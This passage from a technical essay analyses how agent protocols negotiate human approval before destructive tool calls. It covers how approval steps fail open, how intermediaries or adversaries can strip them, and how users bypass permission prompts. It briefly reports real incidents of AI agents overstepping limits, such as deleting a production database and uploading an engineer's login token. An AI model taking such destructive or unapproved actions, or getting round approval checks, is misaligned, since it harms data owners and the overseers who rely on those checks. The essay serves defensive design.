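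A required extension has two weaknesses as an approval step. The flag applies to the whole agent, so even a client that only reads tables must support the approval extension. An operator could avoid this by running a separate agent for deletions. More seriously, a client's declaration of support covers only one connection. Unless the extension's own rules forbid it, the operations agent can truthfully declare support even if the coding assistant behind it has no way to ask anyone for approval.

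### What signing a card protects

An agent MAY sign its card. It first puts the JSON into a standard form, with sorted fields and no unnecessary spaces, so that both sides compute the signature over the same text. Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card. AG2's *Card Signing* lists what someone could change in an unsigned card, including the address to call, the sign-in requirements and the supported extensions.

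A signature protects the `required` flag from alteration, but the agent's own check matters more. If someone removed the flag from the client's copy of the card, the client might not turn on the extension. An agent that follows the specification would then return an error, so the task would fail and nothing would be deleted without approval.

The signature doesn't cover the client's requests, the pauses during a task or anyone's answer. It shows that a key holder published the description, not that the agent behaves as described. In AG2's library, signing and verifying are separate options, so a signed card gives no protection if the client doesn't verify it. A client that accepts both signed and unsigned cards needs an advance record of which agents sign theirs, much as a mail server needs one of which domains require encryption.

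### Requirements that travel with the request

MCP's capabilities and A2A's extensions are agreements between two directly connected programs. The chain as a whole can fail even when every agreement holds, because no program is responsible for the whole route. REQUIRETLS, by contrast, attaches the sender's requirement to the message, and each mail server may forward the message only to a server that accepts the requirement.

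Approval can't simply copy this, because the requirement often starts at the server that receives the request. The developer who asks for a clean-up may not know that `project_old` holds customer records, and the need for approval may only emerge when the request reaches the database server. The requirement then has to travel back to someone who can approve, and proof of the approval has to travel forward to the server. Any program along the way could reword the question or forge the answer unless both are protected.

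*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It builds on OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues tokens that let programs use a service on someone's behalf. The proposal is a first draft that four individuals submitted to the IETF in June 2026, and it expires on 27 December unless they renew it.

For the database, the main fields of the server's challenge might look like this:

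```json
{
  "iss": "https://db.example.com",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "exp": 1796500000,
  "txn": "c41f-77a0",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "database", "actions": ["delete"], "locations": ["project_old"] }
  ],
  "reason": "project_old holds 48,210 customer records."
}
```

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. An agent asks for the deletion. The database server refuses and returns the challenge, which it has signed.
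2. The agent passes the challenge back to the client. If there are several agents, each MUST pass it on unchanged.
3. The client checks the signature and may show the developer the details before it contacts the authorization server.
4. The authorization server checks the challenge, decides who has to approve and obtains the approval. This can be the developer, the database's owner or a manager.
5. The client asks for the result at intervals, by default at least five seconds apart. After an approval, it receives a short-lived token for this operation.
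6. The agent repeats the request with the token, and the database server checks it before deleting anything.

The token has to carry the challenge's transaction number, `txn`. The authorization server may also approve less than the challenge describes, but never more. A valid deletion therefore satisfies

requested operation ⊆ approved operation ⊆ challenged operation.

For operations that have a high impact or that do further harm when repeated, the database server SHOULD accept each token only once.

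In this design, the approval question doesn't depend on the model's wording. Okta's relayed confirmation relied on the model to describe the deletion and interpret the reply. Here, an agent can add its own description, but the client and the authorization server MUST NOT rely on it. The approval also doesn't have to come back through the agents as a plain "accept". The database server instead gets a token it can check, and the person who approves can use a different client from the developer.

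### Negotiation remains

The proposal still uses capability negotiation. An agent signals support with a request header, `Accept-Txn-Challenge`, and the database server MUST NOT return a challenge unless the request includes that header or the server knows by other means that the client supports the mechanism. The header is a stronger commitment than an MCP capability, because the agent may send it only if it can get the challenge all the way back to a client that can check it and take it to an authorization server. The proposal leaves each deployment to decide how several agents establish this among themselves.

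Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the challenge if the header is missing, but that rule alone still allows the deletion. The server's developer again has to make approval a condition of the action. A server that requires a valid token for every deletion is safe even if a program along the way drops the header, because the deletion fails and the developer gets an error.

The token also shows only that the authorization server approved the operation under its own rules. Those rules may let software decide, and the server can issue a token at once if it needs no further interaction. Automatic approval is useful for routine work, but a company that wants a person to confirm each deletion has to configure the server to ask for that confirmation. The company also has to run the authorization server and manage signing keys, which would be a lot of work for someone whose database server runs on their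 own laptop.

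## Fail open or fail closed: what the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, a program relies on another program's account of what it supports, and its developers have to decide in advance what happens when a feature is missing. The cases differ in who can cause the gap and who finds out about it:

| Case | What the sides negotiate | Who can change the result | What a missing feature can mean | Who learns of a downgrade | Where the requirement sits |
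|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Version and algorithms | Either side; in older versions, also an adversary on the network | An old server, a network fault or interference | Both sides, if the fallback signal or version marker stops the connection; otherwise often nobody | Each side's minimum settings |
| Email | Whether to encrypt | The server's operator, or anyone who can alter traffic | No TLS, TLS switched off, or a deleted line | Usually nobody; the sender, if it holds a policy | The client's settings or the recipient domain's policy |
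| Passkeys and payment cards | How a device checks the person | The device and the website or terminal; for some cards, anyone between card and terminal | The device can't perform the check | The website, if it reads the signed flag; the bank, if it compares the records | The website's policy, or the card's list, which the bank writes |
| MCP versions | The protocol version, and with it the ways to ask | Client, server and their libraries' defaults | An old server, a slow one or a fault | The client's developer; the server can't tell a fallback from an old client | The client's version setting, or the server's option to refuse legacy clients |
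| MCP elicitation | Whether the server can ask the user | The client | The client can't ask, or its developer left out the entry | The server; the user only if an error reaches them | The server's code |
| Four tool servers | Whether a confirmation comes before a tool runs | The client, and the operator who sets up the server | Nobody can confirm through this client | Often nobody; for some Okta tools, the model | The server's code or configuration, sometimes only as a preference |
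| Gateways and delegated agents | Whether a question can travel back to a person | Every program on the route | One connection can't carry the question | Usually only the programs next to the gap | Each connection separately, unless a token or extension covers the route |

The last column explains much of the difference in outcomes. A mail sender that has a domain's `enforce` policy won't deliver in plain text, whatever the reason for the missing `STARTTLS` line. Couchbase's server also has its operator's requirement, but the code treats that requirement as a preference.

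### A client that truthfully can't ask

Suppose a nightly job calls `delete_database` for `project_old`. Nobody is available to approve the call, so the job's client leaves elicitation out of its capability list. The connection uses TLS 1.3 and the client signs the list, so the server can verify that the list is genuine. But the server still can't get approval from anyone, and the signature doesn't help determine whether to delete the database.

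Two up-to-date programs almost always share a strong cipher, so negotiating encryption rarely leaves them without protection. With approval, the best mode that both sides support may be no approval at all. An agent may then delete something without confirmation even if nobody can tamper with the negotiation.

The approval requirement therefore has to come from the party that would bear the loss. Here that is the database's owner, whose server has to refuse the deletion unless the requirement is met. The client is a poor place to enforce it because the client's developer usually has no stake in the database, and a faulty client could drop both the approval question and the requirement.

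The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows such a condition but doesn't supply one. For example, if one side supports an optional extension and the other doesn't, the supporting side MUST either revert to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. For an approval extension, reverting would fail open and rejecting would fail closed, and both would conform. Extensions SHOULD document the fallback they expect, so whoever writes an approval extension could at least choose between the two in advance.

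### Which defence answers which cause

The older protocols' defences address different causes of loss, and a designer who copies one of them into an agent protocol gets only the protection it was built for:

| Defence | Cause it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signature over the whole handshake (TLS 1.3) | Tampering | Anything the client itself reports, true or false |
| The TLS fallback signal | Tampering that provokes a retry, and network faults with the same effect | Servers that really are old |
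| GREASE | Features that seem missing because software mishandles new values | Adversaries, and features that really are missing |
| Withdrawal of old versions | Tampering, and missing features (by refusing) | Owners of old devices, who lose access |
| Requirements stored outside the negotiation (implicit TLS, MTA-STS, DANE) | Tampering, and missing features (by refusing) | A first contact without the policy, for MTA-STS |
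| A signed flag that the website checks | Tampering, and misstatement by the browser | A dishonest authenticator |
| Attestation | Misstatement by the device | Devices that don't offer it |

The stored requirement is the most useful of these for an approval step, because the server doesn't have to determine whether an adversary removed the elicitation entry or the client never had one. The TLS fallback signal from Moeller and Langley has the same advantage.

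Storing the approval requirement does little to stop a client from falsely reporting that a human approved an action. Guarding against that requires signed proof of a human check from something other than the client, such as the flag in a passkey response.

### A threshold for refusing

Not every action deserves a strict requirement, and a little arithmetic shows which ones do. Let *p* be the chance that the person would have refused if they had considered the question properly. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action and *L* the harm of an unwanted one, in the same units. If the server goes ahead without asking, the average result is

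(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

If it refuses, the result is zero. Refusing is therefore better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant saves the developer 10 minutes by deleting an unwanted database, and that deleting the wrong one takes 2,400 minutes (forty hours) to repair. The threshold is then 10/2,410, or about 0.4%, so refusing is better if the developer would have rejected more than about one in 240 requests. If a wrong deletion takes only 10 minutes to repair because there is a recent copy, the threshold is 50%, and the server should usually go ahead.

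The formula probably overstates the loss from refusal, since a refused developer rarely loses the whole benefit. If they can delete the database on the company's website in two minutes, they lose only those two minutes, and the threshold for the forty-hour mistake drops to about 0.08%.

It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. In practice, the ten minutes fall to the developer and the forty hours to the database's owner. The server's vendor may bear neither and only receive complaints from customers whose clients stopped working. A vendor that counts those complaints but not the owner's loss will set the threshold too high. Payment networks had a similar problem when shops and customers paid for disputed transactions.

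### An adversary who chooses the moment

The rule treats *p* as a property of the action, like the failure rate of a machine part, which is reasonable for accidents. Whether elicitation is available has little to do with whether a developer wants a particular database deleted, so the share of unwanted deletions should be roughly the same with or without the question. Unattended jobs are an exception because they also have nobody present to notice an odd request.

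An adversary breaks this independence. Adversaries have no use for deletions the owner would approve, so almost all the calls they cause are ones the owner would have refused, and they benefit from making those calls when nobody can be asked. Suppose one in every thousand deletions made without asking is normally unwanted. That is below the 0.4% threshold, so going ahead looks right. If an adversary adds four unwanted deletions for every thousand, *p* rises to about 0.5% and refusing becomes better. A vendor who had measured *p* in a year with few attacks would have no warning of this change.

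Web browsers used to fail open when checking for revoked certificates. A website's certificate can remain valid for a year or more, but the authority that issued it may revoke it early, for instance because someone has stolen the site's key. Browsers asked the authority about each certificate as they connected. If no answer came, they continued anyway, a policy known as soft-fail. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks worked 99% of the time but usually failed during an attack, because anyone able to misuse a revoked certificate could usually block the check too.

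Failing closed wasn't an attractive alternative, for reasons listed in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel networks often block all traffic until the guest signs in on a secure page, including the check on that page's own certificate. A fault at one certificate authority would have made many websites unreachable, which would have given attackers a reason to cause such faults. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* adds the commercial worry that users would leave the first strict browser for a laxer one.

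So Chrome's developers dropped most live checks and sent browsers a daily list of important revocations instead. An adversary can block the list too, but has to keep blocking it from the moment of revocation. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Chrome's recent lists held only about 1% of some four million revocations. Firefox now stores a compressed record of all revocations among publicly logged certificates, updates it every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day. The change also cut the median TLS handshake from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the new method came to handle 80% of the checks.

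Certificate revocation checking took more than a decade to fix, and the solution was to remove the live check, so that there was no longer a missing answer to interpret. Approval can use only part of this solution, because a list of revoked certificates is the same for everyone, whereas a decision about `project_old` may depend on what is in it today. But an owner can decide some things in advance, such as which databases no agent may delete and which accounts have the right to delete at all.

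Langley also describes a case where soft-fail is useful. An attacker who emails someone a program may not control the recipient's network, and a signature check that fails open forces the attacker to gain that control. By the same reasoning, MongoDB-style confirmation has some value because it can catch a model's mistakes when the client supports questions, but it offers little protection against an adversary who can prevent the question from being asked.

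### What failing closed costs

The most visible drawback is broken work, especially for people who use chat applications. A clear refusal limits the damage. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, publishes sample code for MCP tools that returns a message that the tool needs an interactive client, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. But Claude Desktop had no documented support for form questions in August. A refusal that names products needs updating as they change, or it sends people to another client that can't show these questions.

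Some people respond to interruptions by switching the checks off. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow certain shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

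Users who keep permission prompts on in Claude Code approve 97% of them. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

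Anthropic published these results to argue for its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake may well check more carefully. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the ordinary experience of clicking through dialogs, and the 13.6% rate would have to be much higher for human approval to be a dependable check.

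Habit matters to the threshold because *p* assumes a person who considers the question. Take the forty-hour mistake again, with *p* at 1%, and suppose the approver catches the same share of unwanted deletions as the testers did of dangerous commands. Leaving out the time it takes to answer, the average results per call are:

| Response | Average result |
|---|---|
| Ask someone who catches every unwanted deletion | 9.9 minutes gained |
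| Refuse | 0 |
| Ask someone who catches 13.6% of them | 10.8 minutes lost |
| Go ahead without asking | 14.1 minutes lost |

With these numbers, a habitual approver is only slightly better than no approval step, and refusing outright is better than both. The figures are again illustrative, but they show that an approval step can be present and correctly negotiated and still be of little use.

They also support asking less often. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of single permission requests. Part of that gap must arise because people send plans back to improve them as well as to stop them. It still suggests that people read a question when it is unusual and substantive. A request for confirmation before deleting a database full of customer records is that kind of question if the server asks for little else, but asking before every write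 trains users to press "Confirm".

Anthropic handed most routine decisions to a model. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have used the automatic reviewer unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the version described in Anthropic's earlier post missed 17%, usually because it recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Unlike a server such as MongoDB's, Claude Code also fails closed. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it prompts the user, or ends the process if it is running in headless mode.

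### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credited one of these, fail-safe defaults, to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. It holds that a system should refuse access by default and define the conditions that permit it, rather than allow access by default and try to list the exceptions.

Their argument depends on who notices a mistake. A fault in a system that grants explicit permission tends to keep out someone who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas a fault in a system that lists exceptions tends to let someone through, which normal use may never reveal. Agent protocols show the same difference. A developer whose deletion fails with an error looks for the cause the same day. When MongoDB's server drops a database without asking because the client can't show the question,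 developers see the result they expected until the server drops the wrong database.

This is a reason to lean towards refusal even where the threshold is uncertain. An operator who refuses too much will hear about it and can relax the rule, but refusing too little brings no such feedback, so that error lasts longer.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and another of the eight, "psychological acceptability", weighs against this one. It requires a protection mechanism to be easy enough for people to apply correctly and routinely. The Claude Code settings are an example of one that isn't. If half the users override a strict default, it protects only the other half, and those who override it may be worse off than with a milder default they would have kept.

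### Between going ahead and refusing

Several designs avoid the choice between failing open and failing closed, or limit its consequences. Refusal by severity applies the threshold most directly, since *L* varies from call to call. Harness does a rough version of this by blocking deletion and letting other changes through. Severity is hard to judge, however. MongoDB advises operators to look at what a tool changes and disregard its `destructiveHint`, because a tool that only adds an entry to an access list can open a group of databases to every address on the internet. In *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, the independent security researcher realarcherl suggests a finer scale for human-in-the-loop (HITL) checks. Reading harmless data needs no approval until the number of calls looks unusual, reading sensitive data needs it almost from the start, and writing, deleting and sending always need it.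 The accompanying demonstration code requests approval on the fourth call to an addition tool, and realarcherl says it could fairly be called a fancy rate limit. The scale covers only when to ask for approval, so a server also needs a rule at each level for what to do when it can't ask.

Approval requests can also reach the person through a second channel. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for human review. Such a message doesn't depend on the client's capabilities. It also applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people, so no single deception is enough to open it. But the message must lead to a page that requires a login. The Model Context Protocol forbids links that are already signed in for its own URL mode, because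 a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user. A second channel also doesn't reduce approval fatigue. The engineer shelved the prototype once Anthropic's automatic reviewer was available, saying he didn't want to click "approve" all the time, though he still checks each action himself when the work affects other teams.

A delay turns the required "yes" into an optional "no". The server announces that it will delete `project_old` tomorrow and goes ahead unless someone objects. If people who don't want the deletion object in time with probability *r*, the expected harm shrinks and the threshold becomes

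*B* / (*B* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

With *r* at 90%, the threshold for the forty-hour mistake rises from 0.4% to 4%. That is a large gain for little effort, provided the notice goes to someone who will read it. If the notice returns only to the agent, *r* stays close to zero and the step still fails open after the wait. Delay also suits deletions much better than repairs to a system that is down.

Making the action reversible lowers *L*, and for databases it may be the best of these options. If the server hides the database for thirty days before erasing it, the forty-hour mistake becomes something like the ten-minute one, with a threshold near 50%. Claude Code already relies on this idea. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check because the developer can review the edits through version control. The reviewer also checks for uncommitted work before a command that would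 discard it. Reversibility works only if the agent cannot also erase the copy and if a copy can repair the harm. Nobody can recall customer records sent to a stranger. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command by hand.

The easiest measure to add is a visible record of what happened. The official MCP libraries already expose part of it. A program that uses the Python library can read `client.protocol_version` after connecting, according to the Model Context Protocol, and the TypeScript library reports whether the connection is modern or legacy. Somebody still has to display or store the value. The server needs to log whether a person answered, the client couldn't ask, or the question failed. This log doesn't prevent a database from being deleted. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss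 such records as a substitute for prevention and find them useful mainly when the owner can act on the news, as an army can replace a battle plan it knows to be compromised. They also warn that a clever attacker can undo the record, so the log should be kept where the agent can't write to it. Its main value may be in helping an operator estimate *p* by counting how many deletions run unconfirmed and how many the owners later regret.

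### Evidence of real attacks

The specifications, product documents and studies discussed so far report no public incident in which an adversary removed a negotiated approval step from an agent's tool call. They describe researchers' tests and ordinary incompatibility, such as clients that lack elicitation and servers whose developers chose to continue without it. Han's experiments come closest to such an attack, but they concerned encryption settings in a laboratory.

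The known accidents have other causes. Replit's agent had too much access when it deleted a production database in 2025. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour records deleted remote branches, an engineer's login token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model that was too eager to help. In email, researchers did find interference with the negotiation on tens of thousands of servers, but much of it probably came from security products.

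The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a server can't distinguish a removed elicitation entry from one that was never there, and the loss may leave no trace in its logs. With little effort, an operator could have the server log when requests under a user's account stop declaring elicitation after months of doing so. Most such changes would come from a new laptop or a scheduled job, but an unexplained one just before a deletion would be worth investigating.
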